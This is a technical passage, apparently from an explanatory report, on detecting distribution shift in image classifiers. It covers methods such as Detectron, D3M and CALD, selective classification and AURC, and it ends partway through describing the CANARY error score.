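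Larger models and broader pretraining also help, as the table shows and Li and colleagues accept. A model that has learned to recognise many kinds of object keeps more of the features that distinguish a new one. Some of the best results are less impressive than they look, because those models had already been trained on a collection that included the "unfamiliar" images.

Developers can also show the detector some unfamiliar images during training. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that detectors with labelled examples tend to do best, but the examples need to be complete and relevant. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), however, trained a detector to separate a classifier's outputs on familiar images from its outputs on photographs of food, and report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* that it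 also recognised other unfamiliar images well. Their task was easier because many of their image collections, such as cars, cassava leaves and house numbers, look nothing like each other.

Training on unfamiliar images may not help a network detect new ones that resemble the familiar classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "unfamiliar" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another experiment, they trained a CIFAR-10 network to make low-confidence predictions on a set of unrelated images. It became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered or differently sourced pictures of the familiar classes fell by more than 10%. This tradeoff could be bad for a hospital with a new scanner, since the model should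 still diagnose the new scanner's images correctly.

### Generative models

A generative model learns the distribution of the images themselves, so it can keep information that a classifier would discard. It can estimate p(x), the probability density of an image under the training distribution, and a monitor could flag images with low p(x). But whether an image is more likely to come from elsewhere depends on the ratio p(x|elsewhere)/p(x), and the model estimates only the denominator.

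Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with single numbers instead of images. Familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0, unfamiliar ones have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the familiar values perfectly assigns low density to values far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, assigns lower density to larger values and reaches 0.92. A better fit therefore does not guarantee better detection. But the wrong model does better only because the unfamiliar values lie to the right. If their mean were −2, its AUROC would be 0.08, while the correct model would still reach 0.86.

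Density can also depend on details that are irrelevant to the monitor's purpose. Suppose half the training images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will assign any dog a probability 100 times lower than any cat, although both are well represented in the training images. To avoid this, the developer would have to decide which differences between images should count.

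In tests on real images, the results varied widely between collections. Li and colleagues used a diffusion transformer, a type of image generator, trained on ImageNet and scored each image by the model's error when removing noise from it. The score worked fairly well on photographs of wild plants and animals but failed badly on textures. The model could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on that collection, so a low error did not mean that an image resembled its training images.

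## Does a detected shift mean that the model is making more errors?

No, a detected shift means only that the new images differ from the old ones, possibly in ways that do not affect the model's accuracy. A shift is harmful if it raises the model's error rate and benign otherwise. The size of a shift is a poor guide to how harmful it is. A change in half of the images can leave the error rate no higher, while a change in 3% of them can raise it by two-thirds.

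### A large benign shift and a small harmful one

Suppose a pedestrian detector is wrong on 2% of images taken in clear weather, 2% of those taken under an overcast sky, and 60% of those with sun glare. In the city where its developers tested it, these conditions make up 70%, 29% and 1% of the images, so its overall error rate is 0.70 × 2% + 0.29 × 2% + 0.01 × 60% = 2.58%. The table shows what happens elsewhere if the mix of conditions changes but the error rate for each condition does not.

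| City | Clear | Overcast | Glare | Share of images that changed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 29% | 1% | – | 2.58% |
| Cloudier | 20% | 79% | 1% | 50% | 2.58% |
| More low sun | 67% | 29% | 4% | 3% | 4.32% |
| No glare | 71% | 29% | 0% | 1% | 2.00% |

Write p(x) for the frequency of image x before the shift, q(x) for its frequency afterwards, and e(x) for the chance that the model is wrong about it. Under covariate shift e(x) stays the same, because neither the model nor the labelling rule has changed. Then

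change in error rate = Σ_x [q(x) − p(x)] · e(x)

An image that the model always gets right has an e(x) of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum however much its frequency changes. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) prove a formula of this kind in *When to Trust a PFN* and conclude that accuracy changes only as data move into or out of the region where the model is wrong. In the example, replacing clear images with overcast ones doesn't change the error rate because the model is equally good at both. Replacing 3% of the images with glare images adds 3% × 58 = 1.74 points to the error rate.

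A monitor could easily raise an alarm about the wrong city. Suppose it uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the brightness of 200 old and 200 new images, and that overcast images are the darkest and glare images the brightest. The test detects a shift when the largest gap between the two cumulative brightness distributions exceeds 0.136. The cloudier city produces a gap of about 0.50, which would almost always set off the alarm. The city with more low sun produces a gap of 0.03, and lowering the threshold to that level would take about 4,100 images per batch.

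Under covariate shift, the error rate cannot rise by more percentage points than the percentage of images that changed, so the extra glare could have added at most 3 points. This limit is of little use for a large shift. In the cloudier city, the limit is 50 points, but the error rate does not rise.

How much a shift increases errors also depends on the model, as results on the Camelyon17 tumour slides showed, but a monitor that compares only the images reports the same shift for every model.

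### A harmful shift that leaves the images unchanged

Concept shift can add errors even when the images stay the same. Suppose a model's grades match those of one hospital's doctors on 95% of scans. A second hospital receives the same mix of scans, but its doctors grade a tenth of them "moderate" where the first hospital's doctors would write "mild". If the model would give all of these regraded scans the first hospital's grade, its error rate rises from 5% at the first hospital to 15% at the second.

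The images and the model's outputs are the same at both hospitals, so only the second hospital's own grades can reveal the extra errors.

### Detected shifts and accuracy in real data

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested three detection methods on the natural shift that COVID-19 caused in X-rays and on shifts they created. They concluded that a model's performance alone is not a good proxy for detecting a change in the data, which implies that either can change without the other. Detection depended heavily on the number of images and the patients' characteristics, so the absence of an alert is also weak evidence about whether errors have increased.

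Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues provide more detailed numbers, mostly from tabular data rather than images. They studied TabPFN and TabICL, two models that learn a new task from labelled examples supplied with the question, without further training. On four datasets, standard detectors separated shifted batches from ordinary ones almost perfectly, even though accuracy had barely fallen or had risen. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the shift.

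| What the model predicts | Change in accuracy | Distance to nearest neighbours | MMD | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission of diabetes patients | +2.3 points | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Response to a bank's marketing | −4.4 points | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Credit default | −2.8 points | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Income, from US census data | −3.1 points | 0.926 | 1.000 | 0.968 |

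The readmission data are the clearest example of a shift that did not increase errors. The original patients had emergency admissions and the new ones had planned admissions, so nearly every column of the table changed, but the model became more accurate.

The other three are more debatable. The study counted any drop of up to 4.8 points as benign. It based that cut-off on a statistical bound, not on what users could tolerate. A drop of 4.4 points means 44 more errors in every 1,000 answers, which a hospital would probably not call harmless.

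The study also included some image collections, which a pretrained network converted into features. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy fell by 4.5 points, just under the cut-off. With thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms, the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis monitors raised an alarm on nearly every shifted batch. Both would have raised as many alarms if the shift had done no damage, as they did on the readmission data.

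### Why unlabelled images cannot reveal the error rate

The two hospitals that grade scans differently also show why no method can measure errors from unlabelled images alone. Suppose a developer has labelled scans from the first hospital and unlabelled scans from the second. The model's error rate at the second hospital is 5% if that hospital grades scans as the first does, and 15% if it grades a tenth of them higher. The developer's data are the same in both cases, so any calculation from them gives the same estimate. An estimate of 5% could be 10 points too low, and an estimate of 10% would be wrong by 5 points in either case.

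A developer who assumes covariate shift is assuming that the second hospital uses the same grading rule, which settles this case. But the developer still doesn't know what the rule is for images unlike any in the training data. For example, the original lesion images don't show whether a smooth-edged, deep blue lesion is malignant.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved in 2022 that estimating a classifier's accuracy on new data is, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier for those data. If some method could always calculate the true accuracy of any two-class model from unlabelled images, a developer could reverse the model's answers for one group of similar images and calculate its accuracy again. If the accuracy went up, the reversed answer would be better for that group. Repeating this for every group would give the developer the best possible classifier for the new hospital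 without any labels from it.

Methods that estimate errors without labels therefore have to assume something about the shift. They can work well when the assumption holds, but a user can't confirm that it holds using only the same unlabelled images.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed a simple method, called average thresholded confidence, for estimating a model's accuracy on unlabelled images. Suppose a model is right on 920 of 1,000 labelled images that it did not train on. The developer finds the confidence level that the model exceeds on exactly 920 of those images, say 0.70. If the model exceeds 0.70 on 840 of 1,000 unlabelled images from a new hospital, its estimated accuracy there is 84%.

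This works if the share of images above the threshold continues to match the share of right answers, which means confidence has to fall as fast as accuracy does. The model does not need to be calibrated, since the threshold can make up for confidence that is generally too high or too low.

The blue melanomas from the earlier example violate this assumption. That classifier was 97.7% accurate and used only the irregularity of a lesion's outline. Suppose that 10% of a new clinic's lesions are blue melanomas whose outlines vary exactly as those of benign lesions do. The classifier gives them the same range of confidences as benign lesions, so the estimated accuracy stays at 97.7% while the true accuracy is 88.2%.

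Real shifts often fall in between. In many of the tests described earlier, artificially damaging the images lowered confidence, but by less than it lowered accuracy, so an estimate of this kind would tend to capture only part of the drop in accuracy. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) groups such estimates with other heuristics that may work in practice but cannot offer guarantees, because they rely on correlations that do not hold everywhere.

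### What disagreement between models can prove

If two models give different answers for the same image, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. The two copies of ResNet-50 that disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet photographs therefore had an average error rate of at least 25.5% on those photographs. Calculating this bound requires no labels, and it holds for any kind of shift, as long as each image has one correct label.

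Disagreement gives no upper limit on the errors, however, because two models can make the same mistake. Suppose two binary classifiers are each wrong on 10% of images. They disagree on 18% of images if their errors are independent, but never disagree if they are always wrong on the same images. To estimate the error rate from disagreement, a developer has to assume that the models' errors overlap as much on the new images as on the old ones.

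Copies of a model retrained with different random seeds can all miss the blue melanoma, because changing the seed produces a different answer only occasionally, by chance.

### Detectron and D3M

Detectron, the test in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022), deliberately looks for classifiers that fit the training images but disagree with the deployed model on new ones. It is based on the idea that the training images determine the answer for only some new images. When they do, another classifier that fits the training images will have trouble disagreeing with the deployed model. The test has five steps.

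1. Set aside images from the original source that the deployed model did not train on.
2. Train another classifier of the same type to give the right answers on the training images and to disagree with the deployed model on a batch of new, unlabelled images.
3. Remove the new images on which it disagrees, and train a further classifier to disagree on the rest. Stop after five classifiers, or when no images are left.
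4. Record the share of new images on which at least one classifier disagreed.
5. Run steps 2 to 4 on 100 batches of the images from step 1. Raise an alarm if the share for the new images is higher than for 95% of these batches.

With two classes, training a classifier to disagree means training it on the opposite of the deployed model's answer. With C classes, Ginsberg and colleagues use the loss

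−(1/(C − 1)) · Σ log p_c, summed over every class c except the deployed model's answer

which pushes probability away from that answer and spreads it over the others. They multiply this loss by 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of new images. In a batch of 50, disagreeing on every image then counts for 50/51 as much as getting one more training image right, so in principle the classifier should never give up a training image in order to disagree. They also stop the training if accuracy on held-out original images falls by more than 5%.

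Training also has to be short so that the classifiers still disagree more on new images than on old ones. In a test with 100 photographs per batch, this difference was largest after about 50 rounds of updates to the network. With much more training, the classifiers learned to disagree on nearly all images, shifted or not.

Detectron needs the original training images and a new round of training for every batch it checks. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a related method that needs neither once the model is in use.

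1. Train a network whose last layer gives a probability distribution for each logit instead of a single value.
2. Take a batch of held-out images from the original source and record the network's usual answer for each, which comes from its average probabilities.
3. Draw many alternative sets of answers at random from the distributions. Find the set that differs most often from the usual answers, and record its disagreement rate.
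4. Repeat this on many batches from the original source.
5. Do the same for a batch of new images, and raise an alarm if its disagreement rate is above the chosen percentile of the original ones.

For example, three alternative sets of answers might differ from the usual answers on 4, 7 and 5 images in a batch of 50. The batch's score is the largest fraction, 7/50, or 14%. If only one in ten original batches scores above 12%, a monitor set to a 10% false alarm rate would flag this batch.

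The table shows how often each method detected two harmful shifts in images. Models are less accurate on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The first row shows results for a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the model's softmax probabilities. One version of Detectron uses the disagreement rate, and the other uses the entropy of the classifiers' average probabilities, which is high when the classifiers are undecided.

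| Method | False alarms allowed | CIFAR-10.1: 10 images | 20 | 50 | Camelyon17: 10 images | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities | 5% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 16% | 38% | 87% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 5% | 33% | 52% | 68% | 14% | 26% | 82% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 5% | 37% | 54% | 83% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Detectron, entropy | 5% | 35% | 56% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
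| D3M | 10% | 40% | 45% | 74% | 89% | 93% | 99% |

Detectron has a large advantage on small batches. With ten tissue patches, it detected the new hospital 97% of the time, compared with 16% for the softmax test. D3M did almost as well, but the comparison favors it because it was allowed twice the false-alarm rate. D3M's detection rate also varied widely between runs on a set of heart-disease records, averaging 25% with 20 records, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

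### Does forced disagreement measure harm?

All of the shifts in the table were harmful, so these results do not show whether either method also flags benign shifts. The theorem behind Detectron does not show this either, because it proves that covariate shift must be present if a classifier is sufficiently more likely to disagree on new data than on old data, but not that accuracy has fallen. The CIFAR experiment gives better evidence of a link with errors. As Ginsberg and colleagues added classifiers, accuracy rose on the images that all the classifiers still agreed about, which suggests that many of the deployed model's mistakes were among the images they disagreed about.

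Detectron can also miss a harmful shift if the training data favour an unreliable cue. In the earlier X-ray example, a marker predicted the diagnosis better than the shadow in the lung at one hospital but was useless at the next. Suppose the deployed model follows the marker, and any classifier of its type can use only these two cues. The additional classifiers will follow the marker too, because following the shadow where the cues conflict would mean getting more training images wrong. They will therefore agree with the deployed model at both hospitals, and Detectron won't flag the shift even though the error rate rises from 5% to 50%.

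D3M has a different weakness in that confident errors, such as the blue melanoma, would hardly affect its score. Its variation comes only from the last layer, so the alternative answers tended to be too similar. To get more variety, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues soften the probabilities and pick each answer at random in proportion to them. If the model's answer has a softened probability of 0.90, the picked answer will differ from it about 10% of the time. The score therefore rises when confidence falls.

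D3M was tested on a benign shift, although with hospital records instead of images. A model trained on records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days kept its accuracy on later records, and D3M raised few alarms on them compared with the other monitors. In a second test, the model was trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and lost accuracy as the share of patients from other age groups grew. D3M detected this about as well as the other monitors did. D3M also provably separates harmful from benign shifts, but only under assumptions about how the data change and how the true labels behave.

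Later work with the same general approach was less successful on benign shifts. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues built a monitor called CALD, which briefly retrains the last part of a model to change its answers on a new batch while keeping its answers correct on a small labelled set from the original source. If the new batch resembles the original data, these goals conflict and the loss on the labelled set stays high. An unusually low loss therefore triggers the alarm.

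CALD balanced detection and false alarms better than the 15 methods it was compared with. It still raised an alarm on more than 90% of batches of the readmission data, even though accuracy had risen. Its signal was 0.35 on the readmission data with TabPFN, but 0.07 on the Camelyon17 slides, where accuracy had fallen by 8.9 points. The paper's explanation, based on the formula for the change in error, is that CALD's signal responds to changes anywhere in the data, while accuracy depends only on changes where the model is wrong.

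### Tracking errors with labels, and with predicted errors

If correct labels arrive during deployment, none of these assumptions is necessary. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) developed a test that tracks the model's average error since deployment began. After every new label, the test calculates a lower bound on this average. It raises an alarm when this lower bound is higher than an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance chosen by the user.

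Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence to avoid the false alarms that come with repeated testing. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability, such as 95%, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a fixed limit, even if the test runs for years. The test works for any kind of shift, so it would detect the second hospital's different grading.

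Suppose the original error rate is at most 6% and the tolerance is 2 points, so the lower bound has to pass 8%. If the model is wrong on 15% of images from the first day, a standard bound for a single check would pass 8% after about 300 labels. A confidence sequence would need somewhat more.

A late shift takes longer to detect because the test averages over the whole deployment. If the model has processed 10,000 images with an error rate of 5%, and the rate then jumps to 15%, the average does not reach 8% until nearly 4,300 images later.

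Amoukou and colleagues adapt the test to cases where labels arrive late or never by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. They use labelled data from the original source to choose a threshold for the predicted error, so that images above it mostly have high true errors. In their setup, at most 20% of the images above the threshold may be false positives. During deployment, the test tracks the share of images above the threshold instead of the share of wrong answers.

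The guarantee against false alarms now depends on the share of images that the second model flags even though the first model handles them well being no higher in deployment than it was originally. Suppose that a hospital starts to receive more faint but readable X-rays. If the second model has learned that faint X-rays often lead to errors, it may flag them all, and the test may raise an alarm even if the diagnoses are right. The second model may also miss errors, because it can learn only from the kinds of error that occurred in its training data.

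Amoukou and colleagues tried the test on photographs of celebrities, using a classifier that did badly on men with blond hair. After 4,990 images, they switched to showing it mostly blond men. The second model's predictions explained only about a third of the variation in the classifier's errors (R² of 0.35), but the test's lower bound stayed close to the one calculated from the true errors. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors reacted much later. The conditions were favourable because the second model was trained on the same collection, so its training data presumably included blond men and the classifier's errors on them.

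The test detected 48% of the harmful natural shifts in census records from US states, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Many of the shifts it missed may have been small, because the experiment counted any rise in error as harmful.

### Reproducing a shift on labelled data

An estimate can also be wrong because the same change in the data can have different causes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which customers will leave. When the records show a fall in listening, customers may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a fault in the data system may have replaced some of the listening counts with zeros, while customers listen as much as before.

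They simulated both causes and compared two ways to estimate the model's performance without new labels. Importance weighting, the correction described earlier, assumes that the link between records and outcomes has not changed. Optimal transport pairs old records with new ones and keeps the old outcomes, and so assumes that only the recorded values have changed. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1-score, which combines the share of departures the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right, on a scale from 0 to 1.

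| What changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault set half of the records to zero | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption was right. When both changes happened together, assuming that performance had stayed the same gave an error of 0.06, which was lower than either method's error.

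In counterfactual model testing, engineers first try to find the cause of the shift. They use records of how the data system works to identify faults, reproduce those faults on old data with known outcomes, and adjust the mix of customers to match the current one. They then run the model on this data to estimate its current performance. By leaving out one fault at a time, they can also estimate how much repairing it would help. In experiments with real datasets and simulated faults, treating data faults and changes in the customer mix separately generally improved the estimates.

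The experiments used tabular data, but the same reasoning applies to images. If a hospital knows that a new scanner setting blurs its X-rays, it can blur old labelled X-rays by the same amount and count the model's errors. This estimate is more accurate the more closely the added blur matches the real blur, and it leaves out the effects of any change that nobody has identified.

### What shift detection is still good for

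A shift alarm is a reason to stop relying on the old accuracy figure, even if the model turns out to be as accurate as before. The sensible response is to get labels for some of the new images and count the model's errors. In the cloudier city, withdrawing the model because of the alarm alone would remove a detector that works as well as it did before.

Monitoring for shift can also raise an alarm long before labels are available. A breast-screening service may wait years to learn which cancers its model missed, but it can immediately compare this week's mammograms with last month's. Kore and colleagues argue for monitoring the data in situations like this, where labels are too expensive for real-time evaluation, and also in those where another program generates the labels automatically.

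Some shifts need a response whatever the error rate. If a scanner starts to invert its colours, or a software fault sends the model X-rays of hands instead of chests, staff should repair the fault without first working out how many diagnoses it has affected. Shift detection works well for such faults because they change many images in obvious ways.

After labels have shown that errors are rising, shift detection can also help find the cause. It might be a new scanner, a different group of patients or a change in how doctors assign grades, and the hospital can't tell which from an error count alone. If the images have changed, the hospital can look for the scanner or patient group responsible. If a sensitive test on large batches finds no change in the images, it should check the labels.

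## Can individual wrong predictions be caught?

Many wrong predictions can be caught, but no known score catches them reliably. A model's ordinary softmax confidence catches many of its errors, and more elaborate scores have so far improved on it only a little. After a distribution shift, all of these scores can miss many more errors.

### Accepting some answers and referring the rest

A hospital that learns that its model's error rate has risen still has to decide what to do with each new X-ray. It can use selective classification, the practice described earlier of accepting confident answers and referring the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of images whose answers the system accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted answers. For a confidence score g and a threshold τ,

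coverage(τ) = (images with g(x) ≥ τ) / (all images)

selective risk(τ) = (wrong answers with g(x) ≥ τ) / (images with g(x) ≥ τ)

In an invented example, a model gets 60 of 1,000 images wrong before a shift and 200 of 1,000 after it. The threshold stays the same.

| | Accepted | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk | Referred | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 800 | 24 | 80% | 3% | 200 | 36 |
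| After the shift | 700 | 105 | 70% | 15% | 300 | 95 |

The model's confidence fell on enough of the shifted images that the system referred 100 more than before and caught 95 errors instead of 36. However, 105 wrong answers still passed the threshold, more than four times as many as before. The staff who review referrals would not see these silent errors and might conclude that the safeguard was working well.

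Choosing the threshold carefully in advance does not prevent this. Jaeger and colleagues used labelled images to find a threshold that would keep selective risk at or below 15% on CIFAR-100. The risk stayed within that limit on ordinary test images but began to exceed it when they damaged the images. The hospital could raise its threshold after the shift, but how many of the 105 errors this would remove depends on how their scores rank among those of the 595 right answers.

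### Measuring every threshold at once

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. Take the five answers used earlier to explain AUROC. From most to least confident, they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. If the system accepts only the most confident answer, its selective risk is 0. If it accepts the top two, three, four or five answers, the risk is 0, 1/3, 1/4 or 2/5, respectively. The average of these five values is 0.197, so the AURC is 19.7%.

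A perfect ranking would put both wrong answers last, which gives an AURC of 13%. The difference of 6.7 points, called the excess AURC, measures only the quality of the ranking. If a model is wrong on a share r of the images in a large test set, its AURC is r + (1 − r) · ln(1 − r) with a perfect ranking and r with a random one. For a model that is wrong on 20% of images, these values are about 2% and 20%.

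AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as the ranking, and Jaeger and colleagues recommend it for that reason. Some confidence scores require training the classifier differently. If this makes the classifier less accurate but the extra errors are easy to spot, AUROC may go up even though the system as a whole has not improved.

### Why a calibrated model still makes silent errors

Calibrated confidences can be used to estimate how many answers are wrong, but not which ones. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected number of silent errors is the sum of (1 − confidence) over its accepted answers. With 800 accepted answers and an average confidence of 0.97, that is 800 × 0.03 = 24 silent errors, the same number as in the example before the shift.

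Calibration also limits the selective risk. If a model is calibrated on the images it now receives, on average no more than 10% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.90 or above will be wrong. In the example, a selective risk of 15% at that threshold would show that the shift had made the model overconfident. Better calibration under shift, which some newer models have on web photographs, would therefore lower the selective risk.

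Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, show that a badly calibrated model can be as good as a calibrated one at ranking its predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. They simulated two models that give the same answers. The first is calibrated, with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1. The second replaces each confidence c with 0.9 + 0.1c, so it is always at least 90% confident. The models' expected calibration errors are 0.02 and 0.45, but both have an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors. A threshold of 0.80 on the first model refers the same images as a threshold of 0.98 on the second.

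### Softmax against the methods meant to replace it

The four research fields that Jaeger and colleagues criticised had seldom compared their methods with each other. Studies of misclassification detection and selective classification mostly used test images from the training source. Studies of out-of-distribution detection used images of new classes, and studies of uncertainty often scored ranking and calibration together. Jaeger and colleagues ran methods from all four fields through the same test, using classifiers they trained on six image collections, including tumour slides and wildlife photographs. The test images included images from the training source, damaged images, unseen varieties of known classes, images from new hospitals and camera sites, and images of new classes.

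Softmax confidence had the best or nearly the best AURC on every kind of test except new classes. In some cases, the best-scoring version used Monte Carlo dropout, the dropout method described earlier. Methods designed to detect errors struggled to beat softmax even on the datasets their inventors had tested them on.

One of these methods, ConfidNet, trains a second network to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Its inventors reported that it beat Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100, and it still did by AUROC. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so dropout had the lower AURC (6.7% against 7.3%) and would have left fewer silent errors on those images.

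Rounding probably made softmax look worse than it is in some earlier comparisons. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the softmax probability rounds to exactly 1 once the leading logit is about 17 ahead of the others, so answers with leads of 17 and 30 tie, although the second should rank higher. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the probability rounded to 1 on 82% of test images. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the softmax score's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949, a larger gain than most new methods offer.

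Bernhardt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for medical images, mostly without distribution shift. They compared nine confidence scores on six datasets, from breast ultrasound to retinal photographs, and none consistently beat softmax.

### Four medical tasks under shift

Bungert and colleagues extended the test of Jaeger and colleagues to four biomedical tasks with several kinds of shift. For chest X-rays, they combined three public collections and held one out of training as the new source. For skin lesions, they held out either one clinic or two kinds of lesion, one benign and one malignant. They also corrupted images with blur, noise, distortion and changes in brightness. The table gives the AURC in per cent for four of the nine scores they tested. DeepGamblers trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain.

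| Task | Test images | Softmax | Monte Carlo dropout | ConfidNet | DeepGamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Familiar | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 19.4 |
| | Damaged | 18.6 | 17.9 | 18.5 | 26.5 |
| | New source | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 32.8 |
| Skin lesions | Familiar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| | Damaged | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| | New clinic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| | Unseen kinds of lesion | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 46.8 |
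| Cells under a microscope | Familiar | 13.3 | 12.6 | 21.9 | 10.6 |
| | Damaged | 55.6 | 56.5 | 63.7 | 55.0 |
| | New batches | 32.4 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 38.1 |
| Lung nodules on CT | Familiar | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| | Damaged | 8.2 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| | Unseen kinds of nodule | 12.1 | 11.5 | 15.7 | 15.0 |

The skin-lesion model shows that good results on familiar images may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. With softmax confidence, its AURC was 0.5% on familiar lesions and 0.8% at new clinics, but 49.3% on unseen kinds of lesion. Averaged over all levels of coverage, about half of the accepted answers on those unseen kinds were wrong, so the model did about as well as random guessing between "benign" and "malignant". Some of the new benign lesions had rough skin and irregular shapes, like the malignant lesions in the training images.

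Both the classifier and the score may have contributed to that result, and AURC does not separate their effects. If the classifier was wrong on half of these lesions, a perfect ranking would have given an AURC of 15%. The AURC for familiar lesions may be low partly because most lesions in these collections are benign, which makes a low error rate easier to reach. AURC also counts a missed cancer the same as a false alarm.

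Monte Carlo dropout was the best method overall, but it never lowered the AURC by more than about one point compared with softmax. It made no difference on skin lesions and was slightly worse on damaged cell images. Some methods did well under one shift and badly under a similar one. DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence score beat all the others when the new skin-lesion clinic was Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, but did poorly when it was Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. Dropout helped on brightened chest X-rays and hurt on darkened ones. A hospital that does not know which shift to expect therefore has no clear reason to prefer one of these methods. Bungert and colleagues conclude that the rate of silent errors was too high for clinical use in three of the four tasks.

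### Why scores for unusual images do poorly here

Scores designed to detect unusual images do poorly at catching the errors that softmax misses. This is because a wrong answer often comes from an ordinary image that lies between two classes, and an unusual image may be easy to classify.

In the earlier skin-lesion classifier, malignant lesions average 2 on outline irregularity and benign ones average −2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A lesion at 5 is three standard deviations from the malignant average, but the chance that "malignant" is wrong is about two in a billion. A lesion at 0.25 is only 1.75 standard deviations from the same average, but the chance of error is 27%. Softmax confidence correctly ranks the second lesion as more suspicious, while distance ranks the first higher.

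*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that the two resulting mistakes have different consequences. Rejecting a correct answer on an unusual image makes the system less useful, and accepting a wrong answer on a familiar-looking one makes it less safe.

Jaeger and colleagues tested where each approach works. The table compares their results for softmax and the Mahalanobis distance on vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet.

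| Training collection | Test images | AURC, softmax | AURC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | New camera sites | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Tumour slides | New hospital | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unseen varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Damaged | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | With new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| House numbers | With digits left out of training | 14.7% | 12.4% |

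Distance was better only in the last two rows, where the test included new classes. The model's answer is always wrong for an image from a new class, so detecting that the image is unusual also detects the error. The first four rows better represent a hospital with a new scanner.

The usual test for out-of-distribution detection can also understate how well softmax works. It counts every familiar image as one the score should accept, including those the model gets wrong, so it penalizes a score for flagging real errors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared softmax with GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, by measuring the share of unfamiliar images each accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. Softmax was 27.54% worse than GradNorm in the usual test, but 16.55% better when only correctly classified images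 counted as familiar.

Adding a distance score to softmax confidence can make error detection worse. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested a ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, on ordinary images. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.923 for detecting errors, and distance from the predicted class's average features had 0.822. A logistic regression on two softmax-based scores reached 0.924, but adding the distance score lowered this to 0.881. The experiment used one training run and a simple distance measure, so it does not rule out a better combination.

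### CANARY: scoring what softmax ignores

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, look for the part of the features that adds information to softmax confidence. They start from the fact that softmax confidence is a single number computed from many features. For any image, the gradient of the confidence points in the direction in feature space in which the confidence rises fastest. If the features change by a small amount δ, the confidence changes by approximately the dot product of the gradient and δ, so a small change at right angles to the gradient leaves the confidence almost the same. The features of a ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer, have 768 dimensions, so there are 767 independent directions in which a small change has almost no effect on its confidence.

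This holds only for small changes, because the gradient points in a different direction at each image. It also applies to any smooth single-number score, including the one Shin and Kim propose. The figure of 767 therefore shows that there is room for a second signal, but not that softmax confidence is a bad score. Experiments have to establish which of the ignored directions are related to errors.

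Their method, CANARY, leaves the classifier unchanged and works as follows.

1. Collect the features of all the training images that the classifier gets right. Find the 512 directions in which these features vary most, using principal component analysis, and remove them. What remains of an image's features is called the residual, which has 256 dimensions for ViT-B/16.
2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the residuals of correctly classified training images in the predicted class. Record the distance to the 100th nearest.
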